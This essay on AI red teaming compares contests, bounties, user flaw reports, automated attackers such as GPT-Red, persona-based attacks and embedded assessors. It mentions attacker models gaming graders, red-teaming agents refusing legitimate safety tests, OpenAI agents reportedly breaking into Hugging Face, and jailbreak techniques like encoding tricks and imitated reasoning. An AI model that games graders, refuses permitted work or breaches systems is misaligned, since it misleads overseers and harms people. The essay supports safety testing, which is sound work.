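In September 2025, the bug-bounty company HackerOne and the cybersecurity training platform Hack The Box held a ten-day contest with 11 tasks. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 504 people registered and 217 were active. Success fell steeply with difficulty:

| Task | Solvers | Share of active players |
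|---|---|---|
| First and easiest | 213 | 98% |
| Median | 169 | 78% |
| Second hardest | 133 | 61% |
| Last and hardest | 74 | 34% |

Bozdemir and colleagues counted people as active only if they had solved at least one task, which makes the 98% less impressive. Of everyone who registered, 42% solved the first task and 15% solved the last.

Most players moved on from the easy tasks and kept going until the tasks became too hard for them. Solving an easy task a second time earned nothing, so anyone who wanted a higher score had to try new ones. Of the 217 players, 170 tried the last task, including all 124 who had solved at least ten. Among the 93 who had solved fewer than ten, 46 tried it and only one succeeded.

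The players may still have converged on methods. Bozdemir and colleagues found that familiar encoding and formatting tricks worked very well, but don't count how many players used each one. A few teams surprised the organisers by solving the last task without a feature the intended solution used. The organisers accepted these solutions, which were the most original work in the contest, because they judged only the outcome.

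Altogether, the players submitted 1,772 correct answers for 11 planted weaknesses. If the weaknesses had been real faults in a product, all but 11 of those answers would have been duplicates.

### Anthropic's invited and open testers

Anthropic tested the same kind of safeguard with selected outsiders and then with anyone who wanted to try. The safeguard consists of filters, called constitutional classifiers, that check what users ask and what the model answers. In both exercises, testers tried to get answers to a list of forbidden questions about weapons. The main goal was a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to the whole list. The figures come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and the longer paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*:

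| | Invited bounty | Open demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 405 invited from 800 applications | Anyone |
| Active testers | 183 | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Testers who got answers to all of them | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The open group appears to have done better, but it faced a different system. The prototype in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. Anthropic then developed a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in tests, and used it for the demonstration. A filter that lets more harmless requests through may also let more attacks through.

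The demonstration also used an automatic grader that immediately told people whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas for most of the bounty, testers could resubmit a report only once after learning which answers had passed. The questions also narrowed from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to chemical weapons alone.

Even without these differences, finding one universal jailbreak rather than none could be luck. Suppose both groups were equally skilled and such jailbreaks turned up at random, on average once every 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be e^(−3,000/3,700), or 44%. For 4,720 hours, Sharma and colleagues' central estimate of the bounty's length, it would be 28%. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gap between four successful testers and none, but the two exercises counted success somewhat differently. Demonstration participants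 could pass each question with a different attack, while each bounty report described one approach.

The comparison shows that Anthropic's screening for experience, available time and ethical judgement was not necessary to find a serious failure, but it doesn't show that open testers are better than selected ones. Long individual effort wasn't necessary either, since the open testers averaged about 11 hours each, compared with at least 16 for the invited ones. The demonstration's length did matter. Nobody passed all eight questions until the sixth day, so if it had ended after five days, Anthropic could have announced that the safeguard had held.

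The focus on universal jailbreaks can hide smaller failures. That goal disappointed Willison (2025), a software developer, because an attack that works on only some questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Testers in the bounty found such gaps, and Anthropic paid them according to how many questions they got the model to answer. In nine of the 113 reports, testers got answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because testers had mostly learned to exploit the grading.

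One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the attack had worked only because Anthropic had made a mistake in connecting the filters to the model. The report shows that outsiders can find faults of a kind the bounty had not asked for.

Neither exercise included an in-house team under the same rules, but another Anthropic result allows a rough comparison. In an automated test of its updated filters, the company ran thousands of attacks, some based on ideas from its own red teamers, and found no single technique that worked on all ten test questions. Participants in the public demonstration found a universal jailbreak within a week. But an automated test can't adapt to each refusal as a person can, so employees given the same week and the same prizes might have found it too. HackerOne ran the bounty, and its *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*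 argues plausibly that outsiders complement internal teams because those teams concentrate on defence, but the demonstration didn't test this.

### Unsolicited reports from users and researchers

Contests and bounties direct people to chosen targets. Users who run into a failure by accident and researchers who follow a hunch have no assigned target, so their reports are a better way to learn about harms that nobody at the company had listed. Getting these reports to someone who can use them is difficult.

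Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, but most asked for the model's name without asking for details such as its version or whether the person had used an app or a website. Without those details, staff may be unable to reproduce the failure and may wrongly dismiss it.

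Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models has to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors. As a result, one company's staff may not know about a flaw that another company has known about for months.

FLARE-AI is a single form for reporting AI flaws, with six required fields. Reporters say whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. They can download the finished report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once. Reports about child sexual abuse material follow a separate route, because even sending the evidence may be illegal.

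Results for the FLARE-AI form so far come only from trial sessions. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and they pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the developers then fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the form increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. There is no evidence yet about how many reports would be new to a company's staff. An easier form could bring in more reports of new failures, more duplicates of known ones, or both.

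### What a new finding costs

The main drawback of opening red teaming to the public is the work of sorting submissions. In Gray Swan's second contest, participants submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, and judges accepted 13%. Dziemian and colleagues had removed exact duplicates but not rewordings.

Suppose a company's bounty brings in 1,000 submissions, of which judges accept 130. If 100 of those repeat faults the company already knew about and 20 more duplicate the remaining ten, the bounty has found ten new faults. At 15 minutes per submission, sorting takes 250 hours, or 25 hours for each new fault. The bounty is worthwhile if those ten faults lie in a blind spot, but not if employees would have found them in a day.

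Automatic graders reduce the work of reviewing submissions when the organiser can define success precisely. In Anthropic's demonstration, fixing the grader's known errors would have changed only 0.26% of its verdicts. But the most valuable report may describe something the criteria don't cover, and a person still has to read it.

Findings can also arrive late, because members of the public usually test a finished model with its guardrails on. Organisers can partly avoid this by running tests before release. Gray Swan's first contest included several unreleased models under code names, and Anthropic ran its demonstration before adding the new filters to its products. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a later bounty that offered participants early access to an unreleased safeguard and rewards of up to $25,000.

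Contests that give testers deeper access are usually open to fewer people. Gray Swan runs private contests for developers, sometimes with models that have no guardrails, but admits only vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements. These testers can find faults earlier and deeper in the system, but the vetting may exclude people like the lawyer from Melbourne.

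## Whether AI can widen an in-house team's search

A company that doesn't want outsiders to see an unreleased model can have another AI model attack it instead. The attacking model can try hundreds of thousands of messages before launch, and it isn't influenced by career concerns, as employees may be. But employees tell it what to look for and decide what counts as success, so it may miss the same failures they do.

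### The basic loop and why it collapses

In most automated red teaming, an attacking model repeatedly generates attacks, the target model answers them, and a judge (usually another model or a short program) scores the answers. The developer can read the failures or use the scores as rewards to train the attacker to write more attacks like the successful ones.

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used AI both to write test questions for a chatbot and to check its replies. They had a language model continue a list of questions to ask someone until it had written 500,000 different ones. A classifier trained to recognise offensive text then flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%.

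The researchers then rewarded the attacker for each offensive reply it drew from the chatbot. The attacker learned to keep asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

Rewarding the attacker only for success encourages this kind of collapse. Suppose one pattern of question works 40% of the time, and another, which exposes a different fault, works 30% of the time. The attacker's average success rate is highest when it uses only the first pattern. Every question about the other fault lowers the average, so training tends to eliminate those questions.

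To limit the collapse, Perez and colleagues penalized the attacker more the further its writing moved from its style before the reward training. The "invisible" version had the weakest penalty they tested. Stronger penalties kept the questions more varied but drew fewer offensive replies. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers still often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work.

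### Machine-written and human-written questions

Perez and colleagues compared their attackers' questions with ones that paid people had written to provoke other chatbots. The attacker trained with the strongest penalty wrote questions that were about as varied as the human ones and about as likely to draw an offensive reply. But 36% of the human questions were offensive themselves, compared with 2.3% of the untrained attacker's and at most 19% of the trained attackers'. The models therefore tested more of the polite questions an ordinary user might ask.

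The models also seemed to find some failures that people had not. Of the 100 noun phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. However, new phrases don't necessarily mean new kinds of failure, and the human testers had talked to different chatbots, which may have tended to use different phrases. Perez and colleagues also didn't count the failures that people found but the models missed. The human testers were paid adversaries, not DeepMind staff, so the comparison can't show what an in-house team would miss.

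Another experiment by Perez and colleagues addressed blind spots more directly. They warned that developers who list social groups by hand will probably leave out many, especially groups with few members on the staff. So they gave a model examples from a list of 31 groups and had it name 10,000 more. The chatbot was offensive about white men relatively often and favourable about Jains and Sufi Muslims. A team looking only for prejudice against minorities could easily have missed this pattern.

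The model's list also included gnomes and people who like brunch, so someone still had to sort the results. The researchers had already chosen which failure to look for, offensive talk about a group, and used the model only to suggest which groups to test.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version of the loop. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5.5 to attack other models, using about as much computing power as it had used for the same stage of training its recent products. Most of the training was on prompt injection.

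In a typical exercise, software gave the target an ordinary task, such as searching the web, and gave GPT-Red a goal, such as stealing private data. GPT-Red could change one thing the target would read, such as a search result. It could test draft attacks on the target and study the results before submitting a final one. GPT-Red earned a reward if the final attack achieved the goal within the rules, and the target earned one for resisting the attack and completing its task.

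OpenAI trained the attacker and its targets at the same time, a method called self-play. Once a target learned to resist one kind of attack, the attacker had to find another. Even so, attackers that trained against a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many targets with different weaknesses. In a test with nine targets, attacks that had beaten one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each.

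### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating scenarios from the second Gray Swan contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and humans in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

The 13% figure for humans probably reflects how often individual attacks worked, not how many scenarios people could break if they kept trying. Wallace and colleagues call it an average attack success rate, and Dziemian and colleagues found that participants in the original contest together broke even the most resistant model in 35% of the scenarios. Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5, without any special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test drafts on the target. Some of GPT-Red's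 advantage therefore comes from repeated attempts.

The conditions differed in other ways:

| | Contest participants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Varied experience | Training against many OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.5 |
| Knowledge of the target | Saw only a code name | Could adapt to OpenAI's models during training |
| Time with GPT-5.1 | Only the contest's final wave | As many drafts as OpenAI allowed |

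GPT-5.1 also received fewer attempts than any other model in the contest. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, and a company choosing a tool may not care whether the contest was fair. The result is good evidence that a tool built by employees can outperform individual attacks by outsiders when the goal is fixed. But because the human group came from a public contest rather than OpenAI's red team, the result provides no evidence about how many failures OpenAI's own testers had missed.

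The evidence that the attacks are varied is weaker. Wallace and colleagues base their claim of strong diversity on reading the attacks, and don't report how many classes of failure the attacks exposed. The test with nine targets doesn't establish variety either, because attacks that exploit the same fault can still need different wording for different models.

OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red found a novel class of direct attacks, in which text imitates the target's own reasoning. Their success rates reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red discovered these attacks independently, at about the same time as another research team. But imitation reasoning was already a leading strategy in Gray Swan's contests, so GPT-Red may have found a new form of an existing idea. The attacks also pursued goals that OpenAI had already set, so they did not reveal a new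 kind of harm.

Wallace and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-Red is better than people in general. They write that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. When OpenAI replayed human attacks from the contest, the new model resisted all of them except one that the judge had wrongly marked as a success. So training on AI-written attacks can help a model resist human-written ones. However, the replayed attacks were old and fixed, and a person attacking GPT-5.6 could adapt.

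Using GPT-Red for both training and testing also makes its success rate a less reliable measure of how many faults remain. Training removes the faults that GPT-Red can find, so those left are increasingly ones it can't. OpenAI tests with other attacks too, and says it will continue to use human and third-party red teamers.

### Attacks written in character

If employees think alike, a company could ask a model to write attacks from the perspective of a persona, a short description of an imagined person's job, family, beliefs and habits, for example. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) added personas to RainbowPlus, an automated method that rewrites harmful requests using lists of risk categories and attack styles. The requests came from a public test set, and the personas changed how someone might make them.

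Two of the researchers' four handwritten personas were experts in manipulation, and the other two were ordinary users. A model could also invent a persona to suit each request. The 2025 tests used GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge. For their 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues repeated the tests on six models, including GPT-4o:

| Persona | Success, 2025 | Diversity, 2025 | Success, 2026 | Diversity, 2026 |
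|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

Expert personas raised the attack success rate most, but using a single expert persona made the attacks more alike. Inventing a new persona for each request avoided this problem. Ordinary-user personas, which are closer to the people an in-house team might overlook, barely changed the success rate, and in 2026 the two handwritten ones did slightly worse than using no persona.

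The diversity score is 1 − self-BLEU, calculated from single words, so a yoga instructor's vocabulary can raise it even if the request exposes a fault that is already known. The successful attacks suggest that this happened. Without personas, their most distinctive words included "historical", "prohibition" and "era", because setting a request in the past often worked. With the stay-at-home mother persona, the distinctive words included "prohibition", "1920s" and "great depression", along with "homemade" and "mom discreetly". The persona seems to have added domestic details to a trick the attacker already used.

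### What a simulated outsider knows

A model can supply some knowledge that a team lacks. For example, it may write fluent Khmer or use an idiom that no employee has heard. But it has to draw on its training data, and most of what that data contains about a group may have been written by outsiders.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that the personas can be fairly stereotypical, and they explain in the 2025 paper that the method doesn't aim to reproduce what real people with these backgrounds would do. Neither paper compares the simulated mother's attacks with attacks by real mothers, so they can't show whether the persona raised any concern that a real mother would recognise as her own.

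The 2026 paper also describes a study with 11 people who test generative AI in industry. They are closer to in-house testers than the people in the other comparisons, although they weren't testing their employers' models as a team. Each spent about 10 minutes rewriting requests by hand, 10 minutes using risk categories and attack styles, and 30 minutes writing personas and editing the results.

All 11 participants were surprised by attacks that the system produced from their own personas, and said they would not have thought of them. Some used the suggestions only to break out of a repetitive approach. The participants' responses are the best evidence in the two papers that a persona can widen an employee's search. But they always used personas last, after 20 minutes of practice, and the researchers didn't sort the successful attacks into failure classes.

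The study also shows how a team's own perspective can re-enter the search. Ten of the 11 participants wrote a persona based on themselves, often with their own hobbies and profession. If employees do the same, the model will return variations on the perspective they already have. One participant observed that most of the attacks sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking.

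Participants who wrote more personas tended to have fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.68), while those who edited the generated attacks more tended to have more (0.79). With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that human editing matters. Deng and colleagues recommend asking a member of the relevant community to review or help write a persona when the stakes are high. That person could also judge the model's answers, which a persona that only writes attacks can't do.

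### Expanding prompts that people wrote

Seed2Harvest uses AI to generate more attacks from ones people wrote. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to extend human testers' work, not to replace them. The starting attacks were mainly harmless-looking prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, Quaye and colleagues' public challenge.

*From Seed to Harvest*, an earlier account of the method, describes how the researchers chose 1,000 prompts from as many participants as possible, with 250 in each of four categories of harm. From the participants' notes they identified seven strategies, including vague wording and changing the place or social group in a prompt. Four language models each wrote five variants of every prompt for every strategy, and software kept the four least similar of each set of 20. The models refused some requests, and the process produced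 27,650 new prompts in about 12 hours of computing.

| | Human prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 27,650 |
| Different places named | 58 | 535 |
| Shannon entropy of places | 5.28 | 7.48 |
| Images flagged by a nudity detector | 41% | 31% |
| Images flagged by a filter for sexual content | 15% | 36% |
| Images flagged by a broader safety filter | 18% | 12% |

By their entropy scores, the human prompts were as varied as a set that names 39 places equally often, and the expanded prompts were as varied as one that names 179. Some of that increase is unsurprising, since the expanded set is 28 times larger and the models had instructions to change the places. In a fairer comparison, the models received the strategies but no human prompts. They wrote 1,050 prompts that named 130 places, more than twice as many places as people named in a set of almost the same size.

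Setting prompts in more places doesn't necessarily reveal more kinds of failure. If a request produces the same stereotype in 50 countries, there may be one fault or several, depending on whether one fix would stop them all. The filter results can't show which. Two of the filters mainly detect sexual content, but changing the country is more likely to reveal a stereotype. The broader filter flagged only 6% of the images from the expanded prompts about bias. The rest may have been harmless, or the filter may have missed stereotypes that a local person would notice.

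The 2026 paper extends the method to two other collections of prompts. On average, geographic and demographic coverage grew about twentyfold, while the attacks remained about as effective as the human ones. Seed2Harvest is therefore useful when a tester has found a promising failure and the company wants to know how far it extends. But *From Seed to Harvest* warns that if the original prompts are too narrow, their expansions may repeat the same biases instead of exposing new weaknesses. For example, if no tester thought to include caste, none of the seven strategies guarantees that the expanded prompts will cover it.

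### More failures or new kinds of failure

Automated attackers clearly find more failures within classes that a developer already tests for. They can search longer than people, adapt to each target and try a known fault in hundreds of settings. There is much less evidence that they find classes nobody had named, partly because people set the boundaries of each search:

| Method | Who or what defined the harms | What judged success | Evidence of variety |
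|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues' question writer | Researchers | Offensive-text classifier | Shared wording and phrases |
| GPT-Red | OpenAI | Programs and AI judges | Reading attacks and trying them on other targets |
| Personas | A public set of harmful requests | GPT-4o | Mostly shared words |
| Seed2Harvest | Four categories from a public challenge | Three image filters | Places and social groups |

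None of these measures is a count of failure classes. To test whether an AI attacker finds new classes, a developer would have to list the ones it already knew, give the attacker an open goal, and have people sort the failures it found. Perez and colleagues' list of social groups comes closest to such a discovery, but the researchers had chosen the type of harm in advance.

The judge can also miss a new failure that the attacker has caused. Perez and colleagues point out that a classifier for hate speech won't detect misinformation. Their own classifier had learned from conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots, so it depended on that project's standard for what was offensive. Using one model as attacker, target and judge, as the 2025 persona tests did, adds another risk. If GPT-4o doesn't recognise a stereotype, it may produce it as the target and then approve it as the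 judge.

A grading program can also reward failures that aren't real. In one of OpenAI's experiments, the target had instructions not to use symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, because the grading program would count such a reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attacking models commonly exploited such ambiguous cases. The attacker will keep earning rewards for the mistake until a person notices it and corrects the rule.

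The guardrails on AI red-teaming agents also create gaps. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, a researcher named Dheekonda reports that these agents sometimes refuse to plan legitimate tests on sensitive subjects, such as self-harm and biological weapons, because the underlying model classifies the tests as harmful. He used a more compliant model instead. In-house teams have an advantage here because they can use versions of their own models that don't refuse. Dheekonda had not compared his system with expert human testers.

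The television chatbot shows how a team can miss a failure even with a very capable attacker. If the company rewards the attacker only for extracting spoilers, the attacker gets no reward for finding that the chatbot refuses to name the lead actor's other shows. It may trigger that refusal thousands of times while looking for spoilers, and the judge will record each one as a successful defence. The company will find the problem only if someone reads the failed attacks and realises that the chatbot should have answered.

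## Choosing testers and checking what they missed

Employees, crowds, experts, contest participants and AI attackers may each find failures that the others miss, but few companies can afford to use all of them on every model. A company can compare its own results from different groups to decide which testers to use next, if it plans the comparison before testing starts.

### A procedure in six steps

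| Step | Choice | Usual mistake | Sign of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the harms and the people affected | Which people to include besides customers | Copying the headings of the company's policies | Every harm on the list already has a policy |
| 2. Let outsiders add to the list | Whom to ask | Showing them the company's list first | They suggest only subcategories of harms already listed |
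| 3. Seal the in-house findings | Who keeps the sealed copy | Compiling the findings after the outsiders report | Staff say they knew about a failure but have no dated record |
| 4. Run an outside group at equal effort | Which group, and whether to match hours or money | Giving the groups different instructions or access | The findings differ mostly where the instructions do |
| 5. Code all the findings blind | How narrowly to define a failure class | Leaving clues to who found what | Coders can guess the source of a finding |
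| 6. Spend the next hours where new classes still appear | Which group gets them | Favouring the group with the most accepted failures | Reports keep arriving but the list of classes stops growing |

Listing the people a chatbot could affect often brings up harms that a list of topics leaves out. For the television chatbot, a list of topics might include spoilers and insults. A list of people would add blind viewers who rely on the chatbot to describe scenes, and actors who never use it but whose private lives it may discuss.

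Outsiders should write down their own concerns before they see the company's list, because the list may limit what they think of. The company should also choose some outsiders before it finishes the list, so that its own priorities don't determine whom it invites.

To seal its findings, the company stores a dated copy where its staff can't change it. If the findings are too sensitive to share, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing one word of the file would change the code, so the company can later prove what it knew. The entries also have to be specific, because a note that the chatbot "may be biased" would match almost any bias an outsider found.

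Employees and outside testers should get equal hours when the aim is to find out whether employees have a blind spot. Equal budgets are better for deciding whom to hire. Both groups need the same written brief in either case, because changing its wording can affect how often attacks succeed.

The organiser can test the blinding by asking the coders to guess which group found each failure. If the blinding works and the coders sort 60 failures, half from each group, they should guess about 30 correctly. They would be very unlikely to get 45 right by luck, so the organiser should then look for clues such as company jargon, remove them and have new coders repeat the work.

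A company that can't afford the full procedure should at least ask a few outsiders for additions and seal its own findings, since both steps cost little compared with testing. Even the full procedure won't reveal failures that both groups miss. Capture-recapture can roughly estimate how many there are, but finding them takes testers who differ from both groups.

### Where to spend the next $10,000

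Suppose a company has tested a model with three groups and has money for another round. This invented example uses each group's last 100 hours, and the severity weights show how serious its new classes of failure were on average:

| | Staff | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Cost per hour | $100 | $30 | $200 |
| Cost of 100 hours | $10,000 | $3,000 | $20,000 |
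| New classes per $10,000 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Severity weight | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Weighted score per $10,000 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

Crowdworkers find the most new classes for the money, but experts have the highest score once the company takes severity into account. Their lead lasts only while the company considers one of their classes more than 3.3 times as serious as one of the crowd's. Modest changes to the weights can therefore change the answer:

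| Weights (staff, crowd, experts) | Scores | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 5 | 6, 10, 15 | Experts |
| 3, 1, 3 | 6, 10, 9 | Crowdworkers |
| 3, 2, 5 | 6, 20, 15 | Crowdworkers |
| 8, 1, 5 | 16, 10, 15 | Staff |

A manager who already prefers one group could easily find weights that favour it, so the coders should rate the severity of each class before they learn who found it. Averages can also mislead. The experts' six classes would have an average weight of 5 if each had a weight of 5, but also if five had a weight of 1 and the last had a weight of 25. In the second case, most of the experts' score would come from one finding that they might not repeat.

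The counts are also small enough for luck to matter. If new classes turn up at random, a crowd that averages three per 100 hours will find five or more about 18% of the time, and five would have raised the crowd's score to 16.7, ahead of the experts. Experts who average six will find four or fewer about 29% of the time, and four would have lowered their score to 10, level with the crowd.

Staff have to sort the testers' reports, which adds to the cost of hourly pay. If each hour of testing takes 15 minutes of staff time to process, it costs another $25. This lowers the scores of cheaper testers more, so the crowd's score falls from 10 to 5.5, while the experts' falls from 15 to 13.3.

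In this example, the company should give the experts most of the testing in the next round but keep a few crowdworkers, then recalculate the scores. If the experts find only three new classes in their next 100 hours, their score will drop to 7.5. The crowd will then be the better choice again, provided its own results haven't declined.

### Whether varied groups beat able ones

Within each group, the company could hire the testers with the best records or accept some weaker ones who work differently. The best-known argument for variety is a 2004 paper by Hong and Page, who summed up their result as "diversity trumps ability". People have since cited the paper to support diversity policies in universities, science and the US armed forces.

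Part of the paper is a theorem about a problem with a finite number of possible answers, one of which is best. Each "problem solver" is a fixed rule that takes a starting answer and returns one at least as good. Applying the same rule again changes nothing. The theorem has three further conditions:

- Every problem solver gets stuck short of the best answer from at least one starting point.
- At every answer except the best, at least one problem solver can move on.
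- One problem solver has a better average result than any other.

Suppose we draw N problem solvers at random from the pool, where every kind has some chance of selection. According to the theorem, there are numbers N and N₁ for which, with probability one, N₁ randomly drawn problem solvers will do better together than the N₁ individually best of the N.

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem was false as stated because it omitted a necessary condition, that no two answers have the same value. She argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. In her example, each throw of a die selects a copy of one of six different problem solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly select each solver at least once, and ten thousand will almost certainly select the best one at least 50 times. The "best" group of 50 therefore consists entirely of copies of one solver.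 Since extra copies add nothing, the theorem compares everyone in the pool with one individual working alone.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises the theorem on similar grounds. It adds that an able group can still outperform a diverse one in a fair comparison, even if the able group's members are fairly similar.

Hong and Page's main evidence was a computer simulation, which doesn't have to meet the theorem's conditions. It used a loop of 2,000 points with random heights, where higher points represented better answers. Each agent had three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 12, and moved ahead by one of them whenever that led to a higher point. When one agent got stuck, the next took over.

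*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes. Groups of nine random agents reached an average height of 94.8 out of 100, compared with 92.5 for groups of the nine best agents. The random group won 97.6% of the time. The best agents were often too alike to help each other; on one landscape, for example, all nine used steps of 4 and 12.

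Thompson also reproduced the simulation but attributed the result to randomness, because groups with the highest possible diversity did worse than the median random group. Her test depends on how Hong and Page measured diversity. They compared step lengths position by position, so the agents (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they use the same steps. A group of ten agents could get the highest diversity score while using only ten of the 20 available step lengths.

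Grim and colleagues say some diverse groups regularly beat random ones, which answers this part of Thompson's criticism. They also cite earlier replies from Page, who showed in 2015 that one of the problems was easy to work around, and Kuehn, who argued in 2017 that the others did little to undermine how political theorists use the result.

But Grim and colleagues object that the "best" agents on a random landscape are merely lucky. The steps of 4 and 12 that worked well on one landscape didn't appear among the best agents on the next two. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in height, some agents did well on one landscape after another, as real experts would. Groups of these experts usually beat more diverse groups.

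### What survives for red teaming

The theorem can't show that a varied red team will beat an able one. Its second condition is that whenever one problem solver is stuck, another in the pool can make progress. For red teaming, that would mean no blind spot is common to everyone the company might hire. If nobody in the pool can write Khmer, picking testers from it at random won't help.

There is also a simpler argument for variety that doesn't depend on the theorem. A red team's result is the combined list of everything its members find, whereas a team solving a problem needs only one good answer. Three weaker testers who each find six classes of failure that the others miss will find 18 in total, more than three excellent testers who all find the same ten. A company would have to check its logs to see whether real testers overlap this much.

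*Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, 2023) offers a model that fits red teaming better because it allows able people to differ from each other. In the model, each problem can be solved with certain skills, and a person's strength in a skill is their chance of succeeding when they use it. Suppose there are 20 skills and two teams of two people. In the able team, both people have the same two skills, with a strength of 0.7 in each. In the varied team, each person has two skills that the other lacks, with a strength of 0.5 in each.

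| | Able but alike | Weaker but varied |
|---|---|---|
| Failure that only one of the 20 skills can reveal | 9.1% | 10% |
| Failure that any of the 20 skills can reveal | 99% | 94% |

These are the teams' average chances of finding each failure. Ability matters more for the easy failure and variety for the hard one, though both differences are small. The model also assumes that two people with the same skill succeed or fail independently. Knight and Leveson's programmers often failed on the same inputs, so a team of similar testers may do worse than these figures.

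Research on other group tasks gives mixed support for variety. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) reviews earlier findings that variety matters more when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that diverse groups search in more directions and their members are less likely to get stuck in the same place, although many of those directions may produce nothing useful.

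Breaking a known defence is closer to a technical problem, and the skill seems to carry over from one target to another. In Gray Swan's contests, a few participants accounted for a large share of the successes across many tasks and models. To test a known defence, a company should hire the testers with the best records. To find harms it hasn't listed, it should add people whose earlier attempts differ from those of its staff. It can judge this better from testers' logs than from their demographic background, because people from different countries may still attack a model in the same way.

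### Embedded assessors in late 2026

Outsiders who test only a finished product may lack the access needed to find deeper faults. One solution is embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. In September 2026, after details emerged about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded assessors.

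Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, says the company can't publish all the information relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude from it. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. The access and scope vary considerably:

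| Assessor | Access | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | "Employee-like" access for six people | Risk assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether its safeguards would detect this |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings | Monitoring and debugging training |
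| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of a model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation |

METR and Transluce could provide unusually direct evidence about blind spots at OpenAI, because both will examine what the company's own tests miss. METR can set its own priorities within a training run that OpenAI selected. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, expected to start only in early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested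 and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what it couldn't examine.

Goodfire's position is different because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### Who controls what the assessors publish

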